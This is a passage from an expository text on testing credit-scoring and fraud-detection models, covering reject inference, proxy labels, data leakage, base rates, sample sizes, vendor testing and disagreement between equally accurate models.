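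Kozodoi and colleagues had a rare chance to measure the gap because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the normal way. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the two groups are otherwise comparable, 73% to 84% of refused applicants would have fallen behind. On that estimate, most refusals were right, but 16% to 27% of the people refused would have paid. When the researchers tested a model on accepted applicants only, its AUC typically differed by 0.12 from the AUC on the random sample, which was about 0.80. An error of that size could easily change which model a lender buys.

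### Reject inference

Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes with estimates, which is called reject inference. The simplest version labels every refused applicant as a default. In "hard cutoff" labelling, a model trained on accepted applicants scores the refused ones for default risk, and those above a chosen score count as defaults. "Parcelling" divides refused applicants into score bands, and an analyst assigns each band a default rate, usually higher than the rate among accepted applicants with similar scores. Reweighting gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, without adding any labels.

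Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine methods on Monedo's random sample. The last column of the table shows the share of bad loans each model would have approved, averaged over acceptance rates of 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
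| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| The researchers' own method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Only four of the nine methods did better overall than ignoring refused applicants, and three of the four were barely better. The best method adds only refused applicants who are neither too similar to the accepted ones nor too different from them. Its developers ran the comparison, and even they describe reject inference as a difficult problem with modest potential.

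In the worked example, the model gives refused low-income applicants a 5% chance of default, so hard cutoff labelling would record all 300 as good borrowers and the next model would predict an even lower risk for them. Parcelling would work if the analyst multiplied these applicants' default rate by six, but the analyst could not work out that number from the data. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) finds the same problem in the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. The data do not determine the error that reject inference is supposed to correct. The author had earlier co-written a study that applied such a correction to the same data.

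Lenders sometimes mistake a model's agreement with past decisions for evidence that those decisions were right. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of lending to small Malaysian businesses, used a model trained on approved applicants to score 264 refused ones. The model rated none of them low-risk, and the study treats this as a sign that the refusals reflected real risk. But nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The officers in the worked example could have made the same mistake with a model that also used data on savings.

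Estimated outcomes seem more useful for testing a model than for training one. Kozodoi and colleagues took each refused applicant's probability of default from earlier scores, drew an outcome at random with that probability, and calculated the AUC for accepted and refused applicants together. They averaged the results over many draws. This method reduced the typical error in the AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. It works if the earlier scores are roughly accurate for refused applicants, which is plausible for Monedo, where approval was fully automatic. It could fail badly where loan officers used information that the scores lack.

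Payment companies face the same choice. *SR-Fraud* estimates the outcomes of payments in a high-risk band from the outcomes in the band below. In its test, the system's recall was 12.3 percentage points higher than an older model's with these estimates, and 15.0 points higher with the true labels. The estimates were good enough to choose which kind of payment to release, but could not show whether a particular blocked payment was legitimate.

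### Approving a few cases at random

The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the lender would normally refuse, and see whether they repay. If the lender in the example made 50 loans to low-income applicants without savings, it could expect about 15 defaults, while the model predicts two or three. At the assumed prices, the expected loss on all 50 loans would be about €57,500, compared with €345,000 for lending to all 300 applicants.

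The lender has to select applicants at random and give them the usual loan terms, because a smaller loan or a higher interest rate changes the chance of default. It also has to record each applicant's chance of selection. If it approved one in six, it counts each of those loans six times when calculating the overall default rate. The lender has to wait as long for these outcomes as for any others, and some of the borrowers will end up with a debt they cannot pay.

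A lender can reduce the cost by choosing whom to sample. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) simulates several ways to choose, including weighting the sample by estimated chance of repayment and sampling only applicants so close to the threshold that the model cannot confidently place them on either side. Sampling only near the threshold is cheap, but it would have missed the problem in the example because the model was confident in its wrong predictions.

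If loan officers differ in strictness, a lender may get some of this evidence without making extra loans. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction. Suppose one officer approves 90 of every 100 applicants and another approves 70. The lender uses the model to remove the 20 riskiest loans from the lenient officer's 90, then compares defaults among the remaining 70 with defaults among the strict officer's 70. The comparison is fair if both officers receive similar applicants. Contraction can't test a model that would approve applicants the lenient officer refuses, and it doesn't work where one automatic rule makes every decision.

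Random checks can also find frauds that a tool has let through. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a study of automated checks in credit processing, analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they see all the false alarms and few of the misses. In the earlier example of a million payments, such a team would see 9,990 false alarms and about 10 of the 200 missed frauds. If the team adjusted the threshold to reduce the errors it saw, it would raise the threshold and let more fraud through. Before comparing the two kinds of error, the team should multiply the 10 by 20, because it checked only one in 20 cleared payments. The estimate would still be rough, because it is based on only 10 cases, and finding them means checking about 49,000 payments.

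### Labels that measure something else

A proxy label is a recorded fact that stands in for something harder to observe. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the example of using the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needs. In lending, "90 days overdue" stands in for being a bad borrower. This label includes someone who fell behind during an illness but later repaid everything with interest, even though that borrower may have been profitable. It misses someone who stopped paying just after the observation period ended.

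In fraud and money-laundering work, a closed case is often treated as an innocent one, though an investigator may also close a case because the evidence was thin or the queue was long. A model trained on such labels learns to predict what investigators do. If they close cases more quickly on Fridays, it will learn that Friday payments are safe, and a test against the same labels will score those predictions as correct. Adding more inputs can make the problem worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widespread belief that extra inputs can do no harm, because an algorithm will discard the useless ones. That belief fails here because the day of the week helps predict a closed case, so the algorithm will keep it.

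Some labels are wrong. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), based on interviews with merchants and platform workers, describes customers who used AI-generated pictures of damaged goods to claim refunds. Automatic systems accepted the pictures as evidence of poor quality, and platforms often let the refund stand even after the merchant had proved the deception, leaving the fraud recorded as a genuine complaint. In document review, the correct label can be a matter of opinion, as the Redgrave comparison showed.

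Undiscovered fraud can make a good tool look terrible. In one case in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), the labels covered only about 10% of the abuse. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds, investigators have labelled 100 of them, and a tool flags 800 frauds and 200 honest customers. Its true precision is 80%. If the labelled frauds are typical, the tool catches 80 of them, and its measured precision is only 8% because the other 720 frauds it caught count as false alarms. Its measured recall is still 80%. But labelled frauds usually aren't typical, since investigators find the obvious ones first, and this makes measured recall too high.

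A buyer can check the labels by asking who assigned them, what information those people saw and what they were paid to do. A second investigator can then re-examine a random sample, including cases labelled as legitimate, without seeing the first verdict or the model's score.

### How decisions become training data

Once a model is in use, its decisions determine which outcomes the next version will learn from. If the model is too lenient towards some group, it will approve loans that default, and retraining on those defaults will correct it. Retraining does not correct a model that is too harsh, because refused applicants produce no outcomes to learn from. If the model refuses everyone in a certain trade, the next version will have no new data on that trade and will repeat the old estimate of its risk.

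If a company labels every blocked payment as fraud, the next model's training data will count the old model's false alarms as fraud. If the company leaves blocked payments out, the data will contain few examples of the frauds the old model was best at stopping, and the next model may let them through. Releasing a random sample of the payments the model would have blocked avoids both problems, as long as the company marks those payments in its data and weights them properly.

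More data on accepted loans does not solve the problem. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained its model 500 times on the loans it had accepted. The model improved as the data grew, but never performed as well as one also trained on the outcomes of refused applicants. The share of bad loans among approvals was, on average, about six percentage points higher with the lender's model. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) found that models with this kind of bias were slightly less accurate. A later study by the same researchers, cited in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, suggests that reject inference may not help, because over repeated retraining it can raise accuracy while recall collapses.

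A score can also cause the defaults it predicts, because a lower score makes borrowing harder or more expensive. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, tested this using a rule in American credit scoring that treats several credit inquiries within 14 days as one. A person whose inquiries fall just outside that period gets a score about five points lower on average, with no other change in the credit report. The lower score raised the default rate by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with earlier negative entries on their records, but had no effect on people with clean records. For the first group, the researchers attribute at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default to the scores themselves. Every default that a low score causes counts as a correct prediction, so a company that judges its score by how well it separates defaulters from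 other borrowers has no reason to prevent those defaults.

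## Testing a fraud or credit model before use

Once a business has checked its recorded outcomes, it can use them to test a model. A good test copies real use. The model gets only the data that existed on the day of each decision, the test cases include frauds or defaults at the rate they actually occur, and the team counts errors at the threshold it intends to use.

### Freezing the model and testing it on later cases

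Before testing, the team freezes everything that affects the output: the trained model, the data preparation steps, any fixed rules applied to the model's scores, and the threshold. If the team changes any of these after seeing the test results, it has in effect trained on the test cases and needs new ones. Choosing between finished models by their test results also tends to inflate the winner's score. Suppose 20 models all have a true recall of 80% and the team tests them on 123 frauds. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 87% on average by luck alone. Models tested on the same frauds tend to miss the same ones, so the real effect is smaller, but the chosen model still needs to be tested on new cases.

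The test cases should come from a later period than the training cases, which is called an out-of-time test. Many researchers instead shuffle all their cases and pick the test set at random. The model may then be trained on one payment made with a stolen card and tested on another made with the same card an hour earlier. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) shows how much performance can fall on later data. Its model had an AUC of 0.977 on validation data and 0.853 on a later test period. Average precision, a measure close to the PR-AUC, fell from 0.925 to 0.537. Illicit transactions were rarer in the later period, which explains part of the fall in average precision but not the fall in the AUC.

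The error from a random split varies, so a standard discount cannot correct for it. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of clicks on advertisements, compared random splits with tests on later days. From one starting date, the random split raised the AUC of three models by about 0.014 and made their calibration errors look 26% to 45% smaller. From another date, it barely changed the AUC.

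Credit research mostly lacks out-of-time tests. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025), a study of models for online lenders, lists 47 earlier credit-scoring studies, only nine of which tested a model on a later period. Choosing test dates also takes more care in credit than in payments. A common definition of default is falling 90 days behind within 12 months of the loan. Under that definition, a model trained on loans made in 2023 needs outcomes up to the end of 2024, so a lender could not have used it before January 2025. Loans from 2024 would be too easy a test, because they are closer to the training period than any loan the model would score in practice. A fair test uses loans from 2025, whose outcomes are complete only at the end of 2026.

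Because fraud reports also arrive late, a payment company should train the model on the labels as they stood on the training date. If it trains a "June" model on frauds that nobody reported until September, the model has better labels than it could have had in June.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model is developed using information it would not have in real use, which makes its test results too good. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers that had found such errors in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. They regard this as a minimum because most of the reviewers had read only the published text, not the code. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. In law, one review found problems in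 156 of 171 studies. The list includes no review of fraud or credit research, so it gives no rate for those fields.

Leakage can make a complicated model look better than a simple one. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies of civil war prediction in which machine learning had apparently far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the leakage, the newer models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

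One common reason a test overstates a model's accuracy is that an input reveals the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. The same problem could arise in a fraud model that uses a field showing that the bank had cancelled the card, or in a credit model that uses the number of reminder letters sent to the borrower. It is harder to spot in averages. If a team calculates each merchant's fraud rate over the whole year, the rate attached to a payment in March includes frauds from November. The team should be able to say when each input's value became available. It should also be suspicious if one input accounts for most of the model's performance.

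The same people can sometimes appear in both the training and test data without harm. A bank can put the same cardholders in both sets if it will keep using the model on them. But a lender that wants to know how well a model works on new applicants should keep each person's loans in one set only.

In fraud research, leakage often comes from balancing the data. Fraud is so rare that many developers add artificial frauds to the training data, usually with a method called SMOTE. It takes a real fraud x, finds a similar one x′, and creates a new case at a random point on the line between them:

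new case = x + r × (x′ − x), where r is a random number between 0 and 1.

Using SMOTE, which creates artificial frauds by blending real ones, is legitimate if the developer first sets the test cases aside. If the developer splits the data after applying SMOTE, many frauds in the test set are blends of frauds in the training set. The most widely used card-fraud dataset has 492 frauds among 284,807 payments. Balancing it with SMOTE before the split adds 283,823 artificial frauds, so more than 99.8% of the frauds in the resulting test set are artificial.

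Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, deliberately made this mistake with a very simple neural network and reached 99.9% recall, better than many elaborate published methods. They also reviewed published studies of the same data and suspected the same mistake in several, including one that reported 100% recall. Many of the papers described their steps so vaguely that Hayat and Magnier had to guess the order. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* attributes the inflation to SMOTE itself, because it disappeared when the paper's researchers kept the faulty order but gave the rare cases more weight instead of generating new ones.

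### Keeping the real base rate

Balancing the test set also makes precision look much higher than it would be in use, even without leakage. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Popova and Gardi (2025) trained a logistic regression on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments. Its precision was 92% on a balanced test set but 5% on one with the natural share of fraud (123 frauds among 71,202 payments), where it flagged 111 frauds and about 2,100 legitimate payments.

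Even the 90% recall in that second test may be too high. The study seems to have split the balanced data separately from the original data, so some frauds in the natural test set could also have been in the balanced training set.

When Popova and Gardi trained five models on the natural mix, all had an accuracy of at least 99.9%, but their recall ranged from 63% to 79%. Since neither accuracy nor the AUC is enough on its own, a test report should give the four counts from the two-by-two table at the intended threshold.

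Little research meets even modest standards. In *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (*Computers*, 2025), Baisholan, Dietz and colleagues looked for studies that kept the original share of fraud in both training and testing. They found 1,425 records, assessed 663 papers in full and kept 44. The other 619 did not necessarily inflate their results, because the reviewers excluded papers for rebalancing the data but also for not stating whether they had done so, reporting fewer than four measures, leaving out precision or recall, or describing the data poorly. The reviewers do not say how many papers failed on each ground, and they did not measure how much rebalancing raises the reported figures.

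| Among the 44 studies kept | Number |
|---|---|
| Used the same European dataset | 32 |
| Reported accuracy | 39 |
| Reported the AUC | 21 |
| Reported the area under the precision-recall curve | 5 |

All 44 studies reported precision and recall, but only because the reviewers required it. Very few connected their results to costs or profits. The studies also split their data in different ways, and Baisholan and colleagues warn against strict comparisons between them. A buyer therefore can't tell from these studies which type of model is best.

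### How many test cases are enough

A vendor may report that its tool made no errors in 300 test cases. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with n = 300 gives e = 1%. The test therefore rules out error rates above 1% at 95% confidence but is consistent with any rate below that. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit, so ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

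A random sample of 300 payments is too small to test reliably how well a model detects fraud. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains no fraud.

Recall depends only on the truly positive cases, so they determine how precisely a test can measure it. For an expected recall R and a margin of error m, the number of positive cases needed at 95% confidence is about

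n = 1.96² × R × (1 − R) ÷ m².

To measure a recall of 80% to within 5 percentage points, a team needs 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246 frauds. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, it has to test about 246,000 random payments to find that many. At the European rate for all card payments, 0.015%, it needs about 1.6 million. Halving the margin of error quadruples these numbers. A large payment company can easily collect enough frauds because its customers report them, but a small merchant may not see 246 in a year. Loan defaults are more common than fraud, so about 4,900 loans are enough at a default rate of 5%.

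Precision takes less work to measure, because the team only has to check cases the tool has flagged. A random sample of 385 flagged cases is enough to estimate precision to within 5 percentage points, whatever its true value.

Small test sets make many published comparisons doubtful. In Popova and Gardi's test, a random forest caught 97 of 123 frauds, a recall of 79% with a 95% interval from about 71% to 85%. After they changed the mix of fraud and legitimate payments in the training data, it caught 103. Because both versions were tested on the same frauds, the comparison depends on the frauds that only one version caught. If the new version caught six that the old one missed and lost none, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it caught ten that the old one missed but missed four that the old one caught, a difference that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The study reports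 only the totals, not this breakdown. Popova and Gardi also chose the training mix by looking at results on the test set, so part of the gain may come from that choice.

These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but frauds are often linked. If criminals make five payments with each stolen card and a model tends to catch or miss all five together, 246 frauds provide about as much information as 49 independent ones. The margin of error is then 11 points instead of 5. A team can allow for this by counting cards or criminal groups instead of payments.

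### Segments and the Bank Account Fraud datasets

A model can work badly for one group of customers even when its average results are good, so the team should repeat its counts by country, type and size of payment or loan, new or existing customer, and age where the law allows. Each segment needs its own sample. With only 30 frauds in a segment, an estimated recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The team can merge small segments or report them as untested.

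The Bank Account Fraud datasets show how large such differences can be. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) published them with the fraud-detection company Feedzai in *Turning the Tables*. They started from real online applications to open an account at a large bank, some of which used stolen or invented identities. To protect the real applicants' privacy, they trained a program on the patterns in these records and used it to generate artificial ones. Each of the six resulting datasets contains one million applications covering eight months. Five have a deliberately added distortion, such as a difference between age groups that disappears after the sixth month.

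The researchers train on the first six months and test on the last two. They set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate and then measure recall. They say clients in the industry typically impose this standard. *FiFAR* (2023), a later study, uses the data to decide which cases a model should pass to a person. It keeps the same standard and notes that a fixed false positive rate implies a weight for each kind of error.

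The false positive rate needs to suit the use. In the months with the most fraud, about 1.5% of applications were fraudulent. Among 10,000 such applications, a model with 75% recall and a 5% false positive rate would catch about 113 of 150 frauds and reject about 490 honest people. In the earlier example of a million payments, the same false positive rate would stop almost 50,000 honest customers.

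On the basic dataset, the best models wrongly flagged applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones. About 23% of applicants were over 50, so an overall false positive rate of 5% means roughly 11% for honest older applicants and 3% for honest younger ones. *FiFAR* reports the same tendency. Jesus and colleagues also found that the best models on the basic dataset were not necessarily the best on datasets where the distortion changed over time, so a team that tests on one stable period could choose the wrong model.

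### What synthetic and public data cannot show

Jesus and colleagues had the original records too, so they could measure what the artificial ones had lost.

| Training data | Test data | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 75.4% |
| Synthetic | Real | 62.7% |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 56.0% |
| Real | Synthetic | 37.2% |

Someone with only the synthetic data would have reported a recall of 56%, but a model built and tested on the real records reached 75%. The synthetic data made the task harder here, whereas the synthetic frauds in a SMOTE test set make it easier. Without the real data, a buyer cannot tell whether a synthetic test overstates or understates a model's performance. Jesus and colleagues say that their data are only for evaluating methods, and that nobody should directly use a model trained on them to detect real fraud.

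Real public data have different limits. The European dataset behind most of the studies in the *Computers* review covers two days in September 2013, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a model still works a month later. To protect privacy, its publishers replaced almost all the inputs with anonymous mathematical combinations. Researchers cannot see what these combinations mean, check most of them for leakage, or tell whether two payments came from the same card.

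Public data are useful for rejecting a weak method or checking that software works, but a bank can only tell whether a model is good enough for it by testing the model on its own cases. No public dataset contains the bank's own customers, its way of labelling cases or the frauds its existing controls miss.

### Running beside the existing system, then against it

In shadow running, the new model scores live cases but does not influence decisions. This catches faults that a test on stored records can miss, such as an input that arrives too late or is often blank. The team should save each live score and recalculate it a few weeks later from the company's database. If the two scores differ, someone has probably updated the stored data since the decision, and the earlier tests may have used information that was not available when decisions were made, a fault known as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan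 describe a limited live trial as one of the most common recommendations for detecting leakage in commercial products.

The outcomes available during shadow running still depend on the old system's decisions. The invented figures below show how the two systems might disagree over a month.

| | New model would block | New model would allow |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system blocked** | 700 payments, outcomes unknown | 300 payments, outcomes unknown |
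| **Old system allowed** | 500 payments, of which 150 were fraudulent | All other payments |

At the earlier prices of €200 for a missed fraud and €20 for a wrong block, stopping the 500 payments would have saved €30,000 in fraud and cost €7,000 in lost business, a gain of €23,000. But the new model would also have released the 300 payments in the top right cell. If more than about 44% of those were fraudulent, the old system is cheaper overall. The company can find out by releasing a random sample of the 300 and waiting for the outcomes.

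In the last test, the new model (the challenger) decides a small random share of real cases while the existing model (the champion) decides the rest. A payment company should assign each customer to one model, because a wrong block can affect the customer's later purchases. It then compares the total costs of each model, including complaints and reviewers' time. It should also decide in advance how long the test will run and what losses would end it early.

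Such tests have to be large. If fraud makes up 0.020% of the payments the champion allows, the company needs about 1.1 million payments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.015%. In lending, the challenger will also approve some people the champion would have refused, but the lender has to wait a year or more to see whether they repay.

Amed and colleagues use the term for a comparison of models on past data. Their system regularly retrains the candidate models, tests them on later loans and promotes the one that performs best. This is cheaper and faster than a live trial, but it can only use loans that lenders have already approved.

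### Testing a vendor's model

A buyer can run nearly all of these tests without seeing inside the model. The most useful is a blind test, in which the buyer sends the vendor past cases without their outcomes, the vendor returns the scores, and the buyer counts the errors. The cases must be later than the vendor's training data and include fraud or default at the rate at which it normally occurs.

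A blind test on past payments can overstate a model's accuracy if the vendor collects fraud reports from many companies, because its database may list a card as stolen based on a report that came after the payment. To avoid this, the vendor must either restore the database as it stood on each payment date or score live payments in a shadow run. The live run is more convincing because the buyer does not have to trust the restoration.

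Before letting such a model act on its own cases, a buyer should demand:

- the dates and sources of the training data, the exact definition of fraud or default, and the base rate in every test the vendor quotes;
- the four counts at the threshold the buyer will use, with intervals, for each important segment;
- written answers to questions about leakage, for which Kapoor and Narayanan's 21-question form for researchers is a good starting point;
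- a blind test and a shadow run long enough to collect the number of frauds or defaults the buyer has calculated it needs;
- a version number with every score, notice before any change, and the right to repeat the tests on each new version.

Nobody can fully verify the vendor's answers about leakage without the code and data, so they are useful mainly because they commit the vendor to specific claims. The buyer can check part of the last demand by occasionally resending a few hundred old cases with the same inputs. If the scores change but the version number does not, either the model or the data behind it has changed, and the earlier test results may no longer apply.

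If a vendor refuses both a blind test and a shadow run, the buyer has only the vendor's own figures. The buyer's investigators or loan officers can still use the scores as one piece of information, but the buyer has no measured error rate to base an automatic block or refusal on.

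## Judging whether a single credit decision is dependable

The tests described so far count a credit model's errors over thousands of applicants. An applicant who is refused wants to know whether the refusal reflects her finances or a choice the developers could just as well have made differently. She cannot learn this from a low overall error rate, because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people.

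### Equally accurate models that disagree

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) call it predictive multiplicity when models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions about the same people. Their example has 100 cases, each described by two yes-or-no facts. The table below adapts it to lending, using invented facts.

| Changed jobs? | Moved house? | Applicants | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
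|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | All repaid | Lend | Lend | Lend | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 25 | All defaulted | Refuse | Refuse | Lend | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 25 | All defaulted | Refuse | Lend | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 25 | All repaid | Refuse | Lend | Lend | Lend |

Each of the four models is wrong about exactly 25 applicants, and no other linear model does better. Whichever one the lender picks, every applicant would have received the opposite answer from at least one of the other three.

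Marx and colleagues measure the problem in two ways. Let h₀ be the lender's model and S the set of models of the same type whose error rate is no more than ε above that of h₀. For n applicants, where 1[…] equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 otherwise,

ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in S would reverse the decision. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the lender switched to another model in S. In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

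Accuracy limits discrepancy, because when two models disagree about whether someone will default, one of them must be wrong. The disagreements therefore cannot outnumber the two models' combined errors, so discrepancy is at most twice the error rate of h₀, plus ε. If a lender's model is wrong about 8% of applicants and ε is 1 percentage point, switching models can change at most 17% of decisions. Even within that limit, the two models could refuse mostly different people. If both refuse 10% of applicants, they could have as little as 15% of their refusals in common.

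Marx and colleagues tested these measures on eight American datasets for predicting whether defendants and released prisoners would be rearrested or miss a court date. With ε at 1 percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. The models were wrong about roughly a third of people, so they could disagree more than most credit models can. On one dataset, an exhaustive search found ambiguity of 44% and discrepancy of 17%, while training 1,100 models with different settings found only 10% and 7%. A lender that retrains its model a few times can therefore show that disagreement exists, but can't rule it out.

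Ambiguity is a worst-case measure, since it counts a person even if 999 of 1,000 models agree about her. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the overlap between models' predictions is what matters, and that the problem may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for one person, the conflict ratio, which is the share of comparably good models that disagree with the majority. If 3 of 100 models would refuse an applicant, her conflict ratio is 0.03 and an approval depends little on which model the lender happened to use, whereas at 0.48 the decision is close to a coin toss.

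### How often credit models disagree

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts a finding made decades ago by Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score. All his models with between 27 and 36 inputs performed equally well on the test sample. He therefore could not use the test results to decide which inputs to include.

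*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) measures how often models with similar performance disagree about the same person. Cavus trained up to 20 models on each of nine public datasets, which had between 1,000 and about 250,000 records, and compared the best model with those whose AUC was within 5% of its own. On average, these models contradicted the best one 6.2% of the time for people with the more common outcome and 13.8% of the time for people with the rarer one, usually default. They almost never disagreed where their average confidence was above 90%, but disagreement reached 50% to 80% near the decision threshold.

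Two of Cavus's choices make these figures hard to apply to a particular lender. With his 5% tolerance, if the best model has an AUC of 0.80, one with 0.76 counts as equally good. Few lenders would agree, and so wide a tolerance probably inflates the disagreement. He also set the threshold at a 50% probability of default. A lender that refuses applicants above 9.1%, as in the earlier example, will often have many more people close to its threshold, which would increase disagreement. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that the results also depend on whether researchers define "equally good" by the AUC, by calibration or by another measure. A disagreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without the tolerance, measure and threshold used.

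Recalibrating the models reduced disagreement on most of Cavus's datasets. Average disagreement across the datasets fell to about 2% for the common outcome and 8% to 10% for the rarer one. But on two small datasets where the models were already well calibrated, recalibration worsened both calibration and disagreement. It used only 200 to 264 records there, and the more flexible methods fitted the noise in them. A small lender should check whether its model is miscalibrated before recalibrating it.

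### If the same borrowers had fared differently

Even a lender that always builds its model the same way relies on one set of outcomes. Some borrowers in its records defaulted because of an illness or a lost job that might easily not have happened. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, estimate how much each person's score depends on such luck. They train a model, use its probabilities to draw a simulated outcome for every borrower, and train another model on those outcomes. They repeat this many times and calculate the variance of each person's predicted probability, which they call regret.

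The method was applied to predictions of whether borrowers would ever fall 30 days behind on about 13 million American home loans from the mortgage company Fannie Mae. For 98% of loans, the variance was below 0.0001, so the prediction typically moved by less than one percentage point. The highest variance was 0.022, a typical movement of about 15 points. Predictions were more likely to be unstable for borrowers who had fallen behind.

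For most borrowers in this dataset, then, the score barely depended on chance. The remaining 2% still amounts to about 260,000 loans. Few lenders have as many loans as the full dataset, and sampling variation usually shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a lender with a hundredth as many might see scores move about ten times as much. The data also exclude refused applicants, who probably include more people with unusual circumstances.

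The method can miss the people it is meant to find because it treats the first model's probabilities as correct. In a test on bank data with known probabilities, it usually underestimated the largest variations. The irregular results came from three small categories of 14, 16 and 80 people, out of about 41,000.

### Thin credit files

A thin credit file contains few accounts or only a short history. It causes two problems that are easy to confuse.

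A credit decision can be undependable because the lender has seen too few similar people. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which only three people among millions of credit records share a certain very favourable profile, and two of them defaulted. A model that relied on those three records alone would give the next such applicant a 67% risk of default. If the true risk were 5%, the chance of two or more defaults among three people would be only 0.7%. But a large dataset might contain 10,000 groups of three, and about 70 of them would show this pattern by chance. A 95% confidence interval for the group's default rate runs from 9% to 99%, so the three records give almost no guidance. Most models would pull the estimate towards the rate for similar profiles, by an amount that depends on the developer's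 choices.

The other problem is that the file leaves out facts that distinguish one applicant from another. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical thin files. Half have a 2% risk of default and half have an 18% risk, but the files don't show which. The best possible model gives all of them a 10% risk. It is perfectly calibrated, and retraining it on more records of the same kind would not change that estimate. At the earlier prices (a gain of €500 on a repaid loan and a loss of €5,000 on a default), the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 9.1%. It therefore refuses all 1,000, including the 500 low-risk applicants who would have been profitable on average.

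Equally good models would all agree on these refusals, so a conflict ratio of zero does not show that a decision suits the person. A lender can get some idea of the cause by trying several kinds of model. If a more flexible one separates good from bad risks among thin-file applicants, the problem was the form of the old model. If none can, the records probably lack the information needed to tell them apart.

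Alternative data, such as rent payments or bank transactions, can supply some of it. If rent records perfectly separated the two groups in the example, the lender would approve the 500 safe applicants and expect to earn €195,000. If the records classified only 80% of each group correctly, the lender would approve 400 safe applicants and 100 risky ones, with a default rate of 5.2%, and expect to earn €107,000. That is still far better than refusing everyone, although the lender would still refuse 100 safe applicants.

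A lender that has always refused people with little credit history would first have to approve a random sample of them to learn how their rent records relate to default. Some applicants will have no rent record either. The new data can also turn out to be another group average, as happened in a case against the student lender Earnest, described below.

### Checking one applicant's score

A lender can estimate an applicant's conflict ratio without a special kind of model. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest training a few hundred versions of a model, each on a random resample of the records and with slightly different settings, and keeping those that are accurate enough. The lender then runs each new application through all the versions it kept.

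Resampling the training records matters, as an experiment by Frohnapfel and colleagues shows. They generated data in which half the cases had labels no better than coin tosses, so the true conflict ratio for those cases was 0.5. When they trained 10,000 models on the same records and varied only the settings, the models agreed far too often. Only the set of 200 models trained on resampled records came close to the correct answer. The experiment used a tolerance of 10 percentage points of accuracy, so the models did not have to be very good. A lender should use a stricter limit, or it will count disagreement from models it would never have used.

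The lender can then base its decision on the average of the models' predictions, which depends less on chance than any single prediction, and send applicants with a high conflict ratio to a loan officer. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) tested a related approach on language models, including some that classified data in tables. Checks based on a group of models let far fewer wrong predictions through unreviewed than checks based on one model, and sent moderately more predictions to a person. The researchers assumed that the reviewer is always right, which makes the method look better than it would with reviewers who make mistakes.

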